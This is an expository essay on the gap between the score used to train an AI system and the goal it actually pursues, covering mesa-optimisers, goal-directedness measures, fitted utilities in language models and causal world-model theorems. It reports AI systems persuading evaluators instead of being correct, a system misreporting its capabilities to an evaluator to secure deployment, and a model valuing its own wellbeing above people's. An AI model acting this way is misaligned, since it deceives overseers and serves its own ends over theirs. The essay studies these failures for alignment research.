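# Internal and objective utility: whether capable agents adopt the goals they are trained on

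## The agent's beliefs and goals, and the ones used to train it

Developers of machine-learning systems usually train a system rather than write its behaviour by hand. They choose a numerical score, such as a reward for good outcomes or a loss for errors, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until its behaviour scores well. To predict what the trained system will do next, people often describe it as an agent, meaning something with beliefs about its surroundings and a goal that guides its choices. This description need not imply that the system has a mind. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) compares it to saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way also lets people guess what it will do as the climate warms.

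A trained agent may have false beliefs, and its goal may differ from the score used to train it. Four terms distinguish the agent's beliefs and goal from the true environment and the training score. The *objective world model* is the true causal structure of the environment, with its true probabilities. The *objective utility* is the function that scores the agent in training, whether developers call it a utility, a reward or a loss. "Objective" here means outside the agent, not morally correct. The *internal world model* is the agent's beliefs, meaning the causal structure and probabilities that its choices reflect. The *internal utility* is the utility function that best describes what the trained agent pursues, in training and outside it.

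The *intended goal* is what the developers actually want. It is separate from all of these, and the objective utility may fail to capture it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at persuading human evaluators that their answers were right, without making them right more often. The objective utility rewarded the evaluators' approval, while the intended goal was correct answers. A wrong internal utility is a different fault, because it can arise even when the objective utility captures the intended goal exactly.

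### A weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In their small example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and must answer a question about the weather. In training, it scores 1 when it states the relevant measurement correctly and 0 otherwise. Someone may also ask it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument at the station records.

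A *causal influence diagram* draws this situation as a graph without loops. Circles stand for chance variables, the features of the environment; a square stands for the agent's decision and a diamond for the utility. Solid arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and dashed arrows run into the square from the information the agent has when it decides. For the weather reporter, solid arrows run from the sunshine to the three measurements, and dashed arrows run from the measurements and the question to the answer. The measurements, the question and the answer all have arrows into the utility, but the sunshine does not, because the developers never observe it and so cannot score answers against it. Each chance variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes, or "parents". The temperature, for instance, might follow a bell curve with a mean of 10°C and a standard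 deviation of 5°C.

The diagram leaves one distribution blank, the agent's own. A *policy*, written $\pi(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D)$, fills it in by giving the probability of each decision $d$ for every combination of inputs $\mathbf{pa}_D$ that the agent might observe. With the policy in place one can compute the *expected utility* $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$, the score that the policy earns on average. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if no other policy earns more. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define *regret* as the shortfall from that best possible score:

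$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

The environment may also change after training. Both groups of authors model such a *distributional shift* as an *intervention*, which replaces the distributions of some chosen variables and leaves every other mechanism alone. If the intervention $\sigma$ acts on the variables in the set $\mathbf{V}_\sigma$, then for a fixed policy the new joint distribution is

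$$\Pr\nolimits_{\sigma}(\mathbf{v}) = \prod_{V \in \mathbf{V}_\sigma} \sigma(v \mid \mathbf{pa}^*_V) \prod_{V \notin \mathbf{V}_\sigma} \Pr(v \mid \mathbf{pa}_V),$$

where the star allows a changed variable to have new parents. Moving the weather reporter to a hotter country, for example, swaps in a temperature curve with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The arrows settle what else moves as a result. Smoke and fire go together, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out, but a person who makes smoke with a smoke machine does not thereby make a fire more likely. Correlations alone cannot express that difference. Some changes fit the scheme badly, and Richens and Everitt mention two: new variables entering the environment, and selection bias in the data.

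A shift can turn a perfect policy into a poor one. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers about wind against a second station. The diagram now needs a circle for the wind, with arrows to the gauge and to the utility. Suppose that the wind blows on 70 per cent of days and that temperature and rainfall carry no information about it. While the gauge works, a reporter that repeats the reading gets an expected utility of 1, with no regret. After the jam, the same policy gets 0.3. The best available policy is now to always answer "windy", which gets 0.7, so repeating the reading has a regret of 0.4.

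An agent that switches to the better policy has adapted to the shift. Friedl and colleagues, like Richens and Everitt, therefore treat an agent as a map from descriptions of shifts to policies. They call the agent *robustly capable* if, for every shift, the policy it produces is optimal under that shift.

### Four combinations

While the gauge works, the reporter can earn full marks even with a wrong estimate of how often the wind blows, because it can read the answer off the gauge. It can also earn full marks whether it aims to report the true weather or only to match the printed reading. Then the gauge jams, and the reporter learns that it has jammed.

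| Internal world model | Internal utility | Answer after the jam | Answer after someone corrects its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: wind on 70% of days | Right: state the true weather | "Windy", its best guess | Estimate already right |
| Wrong: wind on 20% of days | Right: state the true weather | "Calm", its sincere best guess | "Windy" |
| Right: wind on 70% of days | Wrong: match the reading | "Calm", though it believes wind more likely | Estimate already right |
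| Wrong: wind on 20% of days | Wrong: match the reading | "Calm", which it also believes | Still "calm" |

Three of the four reporters give the same answer, and each has a regret of 0.4 under the objective utility. The two that match the reading have no regret under the utility they actually pursue, but that utility is not the objective one. More knowledge of the weather would correct only the answer of the reporter with the right utility and the wrong estimate.

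An agent with a good goal and false beliefs can do plenty of harm. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map labels a motorway as the customer's address, so it tries to deliver a pizza and sets it down in traffic. Friedl and colleagues describe an honest football referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen take bribes. The referee discounts their correct report that a goal was onside and wrongly disallows the goal.

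When an agent's beliefs and goal are both wrong, one error can hide the other. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans diligently and scores well. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning. Correcting the robot's belief makes its behaviour worse, so anyone who corrects a system's world model also needs to know something about its utility.

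Anthropic sorts failures in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, lists harmful values and limited knowledge among the causes of most foreseeable unsafe behaviour.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

The paper with the cleaning robot, by Hubinger and colleagues, also gave alignment research much of its vocabulary for the gap between a training score and a learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues first distinguish being optimised from optimising. A bottle cap holds water in because its designers searched through possible caps for one that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything itself. A neural network might run its own search, comparing possible plans by a criterion it represents internally. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is a Greek coinage for the opposite of "meta") and its criterion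 the *mesa-objective*. The training algorithm that produced the network is the *base optimiser*, and the score it optimises is the *base objective*.

If the network computes the best policy for its own criterion, two equations describe the arrangement, with $\theta$ for the network's parameters:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

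The mesa-objective does not appear in the equation on the left. Training compares networks by the policies they produce, so it can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and an agent whose only goal is to reach red things collects the same reward as one whose goal is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first agent walks to the red objects and the second walks to the door.

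Hubinger and colleagues split the developers' task in two. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Their best-known illustration is that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this as an evocative analogy, and partly as proof that such a gap can exist, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

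The base objective is the same as the objective utility. The mesa-objective is narrower than the internal utility, since it exists only if the network runs an internal search with an explicit criterion. The internal utility is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call the *behavioural objective*, the goal that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective (behaving like a bottle cap), so we learn little from the fact that a system has one. We need the representation theorems of decision theory to state when a utility function usefully describes an agent's choices.

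In 2019 the same point also circulated as the slogan "utility ≠ reward", with "utility" used loosely for whatever the trained system pursues. The slogan drew the objection that researchers already used those words to distinguish a utility maximiser, which pursues some state of the world, from a reward maximiser, which pursues its own reward signal. That distinction is between two goals an agent might have, whereas the slogan was about the gap between an agent's goal and its training. Humans show why the two distinctions should be kept separate. Evolution selected us for genetic fitness, pleasure acts as a reward inside the brain, and what a person would want on reflection may be neither. "Internal utility" covers the goals of both utility maximisers and reward maximisers. Levine uses the term "effective utility", and warns that training an agent on a reward often fails to make that reward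 its effective utility, especially where deployment differs from training.

### One diagram for the environment, one for the agent

In recent formal work, Friedl and colleagues use one causal diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for the true environment and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for the agent's subjective model of it. They keep the training objective $U$ separate from the description of the environment. The agent may adopt $U$ as its own goal or pursue a different utility, $\tilde{U}$.

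Bellot and colleagues use $\mathcal{M}$ and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ for the two world models, $Y$ for the observed utility, and $Y^*$ for the utility the agent has internalised. They define a belief as any probability statement that follows from $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, such as an 80 per cent chance that a given treatment will work. They claim only that the model tracks what the agent does, not that the agent's machinery contains anything resembling it. Richens and Everitt take the utility as known, and their theorems on world models do not determine which utility an agent has.

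The value of a second diagram is easiest to see when an agent misreads its situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams to several decision-makers and considers an AI system under evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it chooses which level to report. It gains 1 if the human evaluator deploys it and loses 1 if not. The evaluator can already see the true level and is testing honesty, so they deploy the system only if its report is true. The system's own diagram lacks the arrow from its capabilities to the evaluator's decision, and the system believes the evaluator wants to screen out dangerous capabilities. It therefore always reports "low", which earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while a truthful policy would have earned 1. The system wants deployment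 in both diagrams, so the deception and the regret of 0.2 result only from its false beliefs.

To compare two diagrams, Friedl and colleagues assume that both contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. Their framework does not cover an agent whose concepts match nothing in the human description of the world. They call this problem ontology mismatch and leave it to later work.

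### Capability at what, and where

The question is whether a highly capable agent's $\mathcal{M}^A$ must agree with $\mathcal{M}^*$, and its internal utility with $U$. We can't answer this without specifying the utility used to measure the agent's regret and the set of shifts over which that regret must stay low.

If we assume that an agent has low regret by the objective utility $U$ under every shift, we come close to assuming that its internal utility agrees with $U$. Only the agreement between the world models still needs proof. But developers can usually check only that the agent has low regret by $U$ on the distributions they trained it on. On other distributions, the agent might fail at everything, or it might competently pursue a different goal. For this reason, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short essay by one of Hubinger's co-authors, treats the robustness of capabilities and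 the robustness of alignment as separate dimensions.

The hard case is an agent that has low regret with respect to $U$ in training and low regret with respect to some utility, not specified in advance, across a much wider set of shifts. Does its competence across those shifts determine its beliefs, and does its performance in training determine which utility it pursues under those shifts?

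## What it means for an agent to have a utility, and for two utilities to match

Whether training determines an agent's utility depends on what counts as having a utility and when two utilities count as the same. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences are orderly enough behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some function. But their theorems rely on strong assumptions about the agent and allow it to have almost any goal.

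### Fitting the behaviour and driving it

"Internal utility" has two common senses. In the *as-if* sense, an agent has a utility function if it chooses as someone maximising that function would. In the *mechanistic* sense, it has one if some structure inside it ranks outcomes and that ranking drives its choices. For example, two chess programs might have played identically in every position so far, although one scores possible positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, while the other looks up its moves in a table of the first program's moves. A utility function that favours winning fits both programs' play equally well. But only the searching program contains a score that a programmer could reverse to make it play to lose, and only it is likely to play well in a position missing from the table.

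*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) separates these senses and uses only the as-if one, on the grounds that we can predict a system's choices without knowing how it makes them. That is right if the utility function fits every choice we want to predict. Usually, though, we have fitted the function to some situations and want to predict choices in others. How the system makes its choices is then evidence about which of several equally good fits will also predict the new ones. The internal utility is an as-if notion, but it covers behaviour outside training, so it has to fit choices that nobody has observed yet.

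### From preferences to a utility function

The best-known theorem is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Let a *lottery* be a probability distribution over a finite set $\Omega$ of outcomes, and write $L \succeq M$ if the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L \succ M$ if it strictly prefers $L$. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$.
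- *Transitivity*: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- *Continuity*: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$ and some other mixture of them is worse.
- *Independence*: mixing $L$ and $M$ in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, then, as Levine states the result, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

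$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ge \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Since the choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, the preferences determine $u$ only up to scale and an additive constant, so $au + b$ with $a > 0$ represents the same preferences.

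Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to supply its own. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives these from preferences too. Savage's agent chooses among *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Its preferences among acts are complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those states do not affect which act it prefers (the "sure-thing principle"). Its preference between two outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur, and which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. It strictly prefers some acts to others. When it strictly prefers one act to another, it can divide the states so finely that changing either act's outcome on any one piece does not reverse that preference. A seventh, more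 technical axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability distribution $P$ and a utility $u$ that is again unique up to scale and constant. The uniqueness of $P$ depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, choices alone may not separate beliefs from utility.

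Both theorems apply only to agents that satisfy their axioms, and neither shows that a given system does. They also concern preferences over every conceivable lottery or act, whereas an observer sees only what an agent did, and any such record fits some utility function. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades seem to violate transitivity, but each could be worth a penny to the agent if it values a banana most at first, then a carrot, then an apple. In general, we can fit a utility function to any behavior by assigning positive utility to each action the agent took and zero to everything else. A random policy is even easier to fit, because every policy is optimal under a constant utility function.

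So saying that an agent maximises *some* utility is meaningless until we restrict what the utility may depend on. The trader has no utility function if utility can depend only on which fruit the trader holds, but has one if utility can also depend on the time.

### The argument from exploitation

One argument that capable agents will satisfy the axioms, inspired by the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that other agents would take advantage of them if they didn't. A trader that cares only about the kind of fruit will keep trading round the circle as often as anyone offers, and lose three pence each time. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. Developers, pressed by market competition, will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, and a competent system wouldn't fall for money pumps. On this argument, highly capable systems will therefore satisfy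 the axioms and behave like expected-utility maximisers.

Bales thinks that every step of this argument fails. First, nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay the same penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some outcome, a 0.1 per cent risk, or a risk as small as you like. This agent does not lose for certain, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk, though its behaviour may look foolish. A system that gave infinite weight to infinite suffering would behave this way. Even a swindler who promised it infinite benefits for £100 could not easily exploit it, since it would have to believe that this was the best use of £100.

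Competence does not seem to require immunity from money pumps either. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, and a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each director's preferences are transitive. Exploitable preferences do no harm until somebody discovers them, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms of expected utility also doesn't protect an agent from swindlers who lie or know more about the stock market. Exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a fine-grained picture of the world, and the effort that goes into approximating it could instead go into learning about the stock market, for example.

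The fruit trader raises another problem. If any behaviour maximises some utility, we can't predict anything about an agent from knowing that it maximises one.

The best reply, which Bales sketches, is the weaker claim that pressure towards competence probably pushes systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where someone might exploit them. For a trained system, those are mostly situations that resemble its training. We can assume continuity as a simplification, and we can add a restriction on the utility, such as that it is fairly simple, if we have independent reasons for it.

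This weaker argument is plausible, and it gives some reason to expect that a capable agent will pursue something fairly consistently. But it doesn't show that this will be the objective utility. For example, a weather reporter that always tries to match the wind gauge is as safe from money pumps as one that always tries to report the actual wind.

### Measuring how far a system has a goal

Since some utility fits anything, a more useful question is how much a particular utility helps to predict a system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They compare two predictions of an agent's decision $D$: a uniform guess among the available actions, and the guess that the agent pursues $U$ with some degree of competence. For the second guess they use the policy that reaches a given expected utility while being as random as possible in every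 other respect. When there is a single decision, this policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the expected utility of that action and $\beta$ stands for competence. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

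where $n$ is the number of actions and $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes.

Their example is a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right. It heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts the 80 per cent exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The constant utility that trivially "explained" the random policy also scores 0, because it predicts no better than chance.

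The score stays the same if we multiply $U$ by any nonzero number, including −1, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple fix of making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. Without this fix, an agent that works against the objective utility could still get a high score for it.

One of their experiments illustrates the gap between objective and internal utility. They computed optimal policies for an agent in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the goal region from one square to four. As the goal grew, the score for the actual reward function fell, because more policies do well by accident on an easier task. But the score stayed high when they searched over other utility functions, because the agent always walked to the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those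 squares predicted its path better than the actual reward function did. So even for an agent with no regret, the utility that best described its behaviour was not the one its policy was computed to maximise.

The score depends heavily on which variables we let the utility depend on. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. If we leave out the variable an agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also describes an agent on only one distribution, and MacDermott and colleagues leave to later work the problem of distinguishing a true goal from one that merely correlates with it on that distribution.

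Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For any goal we propose, a slightly more specific one fits equally well, so in their view a score describes the fit between a system and our chosen model of it rather than a property of the system. They add that real agents respond to each other, which makes the calculations unmanageable even with two mice competing for the cheese.

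One of their objections is that a mouse in a grid without cheese counts as pursuing cheese, since every strategy is equally good. This objection fails because MacDermott and colleagues proved that an agent scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. The objection about specific and general goals is better. We can often settle a particular case by experiment, for instance by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but we can never try every swap. Similarly, developers who have only watched an agent in training can't be sure how specific its goal is.

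We could instead look for the goal inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace. This is weak evidence, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and the raw weights of separately trained networks are an unpromising place to look for one. An agent's goal may also lie partly outside it. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no representation of cheese.

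### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim to have found utilities in language models in both senses, as a fit to choices and as a structure inside the network. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They repeated each question, put the options in both orders, and gave every outcome $i$ a normally distributed utility with mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$. A model then picks outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ with probability

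$$p_{ij} = \Phi(t_{ij}), \qquad t_{ij} = \frac{m_i - m_j}{(v_i + v_j)^{1/2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, so a wide gap between the means makes the choice nearly certain.

This formula fitted better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Linear probes, simple predictors that take a network's internal activations as input, could recover the utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were alarming, and no developer is likely to have intended them. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about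 ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, tested on the same countries, valued all lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral answer, but ranked nationalities again on a four-point scale without one. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models always answer "A", or always "B", when they have no preference, and they averaged over both orders to cancel this out. But averaging doesn't help if a model breaks ties by some feature of the options themselves, which would look exactly like a preference.

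Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from the same collection and used a language model to write six variants of each, three with less of whatever makes the outcome worth choosing and three with more. They then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model has coherent values, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41.3 per cent of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The results are therefore compatible with a low rate of cycles, because a utility can get most comparisons between very different outcomes right and still be unreliable about small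 differences.

A utility that predicts a model's choices may not affect how well the model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. The judges didn't know which outcome each entry would fund. They preferred the entries for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better work.

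When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' work got worse, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. So at least some promised consequences affected the models' work, though their own rankings did not. This makes it less likely that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, in which case the experiment would have measured their beliefs and not their utility.

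These experiments support the claim that models answer questionnaires as if they had a utility, though with a fair amount of noise. They don't yet show that this utility guides what a model does elsewhere. The linear probes show that a network contains information about its ranking, but the model may not use that information when it acts.

### Four strengths of match

Suppose that an agent does have an internal utility $\tilde{U}$ that predicts its behaviour well. We could mean several things by saying that $\tilde{U}$ matches the objective utility $U$. The table lists these conditions, each weaker than the one above it. In the table, $U$ gives the weather reporter 1 for a correct answer about the wind and 0 for a wrong one.

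| Strength of match | Condition | An internal utility that matches to this degree and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | $\tilde{U} = U$ | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Same up to scale and constant | $\tilde{U} = aU + b$, with $a > 0$ | 10 for a correct answer, −5 for a wrong one |
| Same optimal policies on all distributions | The same policies are optimal for $\tilde{U}$ and $U$ under every shift in a named set | $U$, plus 5 whenever the sun shines |
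| Same optimal policies on the training distributions | The same policies are optimal for $\tilde{U}$ and $U$ on every distribution used in training | 1 for matching the gauge, which works throughout training |

An agent would make the same choices under either of the utilities in the top two rows, so there is little point in requiring matching utilities to be strictly equal. Only regret needs care, because it changes with the scale. The reporter that repeats a jammed gauge has a regret of 0.4 under $U$, but a regret of 6 under the second row's utility, $15U - 5$. Comparing the regrets of two agents with different utilities is meaningless unless we first fix a common scale.

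The reporter in the third row gets a utility bonus for sunshine. Its answers can't affect the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the expected utility of every policy, and the reporter gives the same answers as one without the bonus. It would behave differently only if it were given a way to change the weather. "All distributions" therefore has to mean all shifts in some stated set, and if that set excludes shifts that give the agent new powers, differences like this one won't show up.

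In the bottom row, $\tilde{U}$ and $U$ differ as soon as the gauge jams. Two utilities can also match in training because they rank all the outcomes in the same order. Suppose that developers score a delivery agent 1 for delivering a parcel today, 0.6 for tomorrow and 0 for losing it, while the agent's internal utilities are 1, 0.3 and 0. If the outcome of every route in training is certain, the same routes are best under both utilities. Then the agent finds a shortcut that delivers the parcel today with probability 0.5 and otherwise loses it. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.5 on both scales. The agent takes it over a certain delivery tomorrow, which is worth 0.3 to the agent but 0.6 under the objective utility.

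Language models may be more consistent in how they rank options than in how strongly they prefer one to another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose among assets with different expected returns and risks. Their choices satisfied transitivity and continuity almost perfectly, and the order of their preferences was fairly stable, but the strength was not. This instability appeared only when a model was close to indifferent, so a test with only easy choices would have missed it.

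Developers who want good behaviour after deployment need the condition in the third row to hold for every shift the agent will meet, but perfect performance in training guarantees only the condition in the fourth.

### Shared variables

All four conditions assume that $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ are functions of the same variables. But an agent can only have a utility over variables in its world model, and these may differ from the developers' variables.

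One can try to avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's raw observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses what goes wrong. If an agent wants certain observations, and it can get hold of a device that feeds it whatever observations it likes, it will use the device and ignore the world. People mostly avoid this, he suggests, because they care about things in their model of the world. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and it was their happiness that mattered to him and not the sight of happy dogs. He therefore proposes that an agent should first learn a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then compute utility from the hidden states $z$ of that model:

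$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

Designers have to specify the utility before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard addresses this problem by having them write descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. He accepts that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

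Even a successful match may not last. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one. Imagine a robot that thinks of a building as a list of rooms and wants to be in room 12. It then learns a more accurate model made up entirely of coordinates and surfaces. Its old utility is not defined on the new states, so until it finds a translation it has no goal to plan for. De Blanc suggests looking for a probabilistic map $\phi$ from new states $s'$ to old states $s$ under which the two models behave as similarly as possible, and then carrying the utility across:

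$$U'(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s).$$

The same problem arises between an agent and its developers, even if neither changes their mind. To compare $\tilde{U}$ with $U$, we need a map from the agent's variables to ours, and whether the two match may depend on which map we use. Sometimes no adequate map exists. For example, a weather reporter whose model has a single category for hail and snow can't have a utility that treats them differently, however well the developers choose the score. This is the ontology mismatch that Friedl and colleagues leave aside, and it is distinct from both a wrong probability and a wrong goal in the ordinary sense.

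How often this happens with capable agents is an open question. Levine describes work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on *natural latents*, which are hidden variables that satisfy certain conditions. If two models make the same predictions and their hidden variables meet these conditions, each model's variables can be translated into the other's. If the conditions fail, two agents could predict the world equally well but have no common terms for comparing what they want.

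## Why a capable agent's behaviour determines an accurate world model

An agent choosing between two options switches at the point where they are equally good. That point depends on the probabilities in the environment and on how much the agent values each outcome. If we know what the agent values, we can infer the probabilities from its choices. Richens and Everitt used this idea to prove that when an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of distributional shifts, its choices determine an accurate causal model of its environment.

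### A choice between two treatments

Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses one of two treatments for a patient. Suppose that a hidden variable $H$, such as a genetic variant, affects how likely treatment A is to work. Treatment A works with probability 0.8 if $H=1$ and 0.2 if $H=0$. Treatment B works with probability 0.5 in either case. The utility is 1 if the chosen treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can't see $H$, but an observer sets the probability $\alpha$ that $H=1$ and tells the agent the value of $\alpha$.

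Treatment A then has an expected utility of $0.8\alpha + 0.2(1-\alpha)$, and treatment B has 0.5. These are equal at $\alpha = 0.5$, so an optimal agent chooses B below that value and A above it.

Now suppose that the observer knows all of these numbers except the 0.8. The observer tries many values of $\alpha$ and sees the agent switch treatments at $\alpha^* = 0.5$. If $p$ is the missing number, then

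$$p\,\alpha^* + 0.2\,(1-\alpha^*) = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.8.$$

The observer has learned how well the treatment works without seeing any patient recover. Strictly speaking, the calculation gives the agent's belief. An agent that wrongly put the number at 0.6 would switch at $\alpha = 0.75$, and the observer would calculate 0.6. But that agent would choose the worse treatment whenever $\alpha$ lay between 0.5 and 0.75, with a regret of up to 0.15. So if the agent's regret is low, its belief is close to the truth.

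The example treats "A would work" and "B would work" as two facts about the patient that are fixed before the agent chooses. The agent's choice determines which fact counts towards the utility, but it changes neither. If the variable were "the patient recovers" instead, the decision would alter the environment, which Richens and Everitt's theorems exclude.

### The two theorems

The theorems cover causal influence diagrams with one decision, one utility and a finite number of values for each variable. They concern the *ancestors* of the utility, meaning every variable with a path of arrows leading to it. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, for instance by fixing it at a constant, adding 2 to it, or turning every "yes" into "no". An observer can do this without knowing which variables cause which, so the theorems don't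 assume the causal structure to be recovered. The observer can also *mix* interventions, applying each with some probability, and can *mask*, or hide, some of the agent's inputs. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all these mixtures.

Theorem 1 deals with perfect agents. It applies to almost any causal influence diagram in which the decision does not affect the utility's other ancestors and the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. In these diagrams, the optimal policies $\pi^*_\sigma$ for all $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$ exactly determine both the causal graph over the utility's ancestors and their joint probability distribution.

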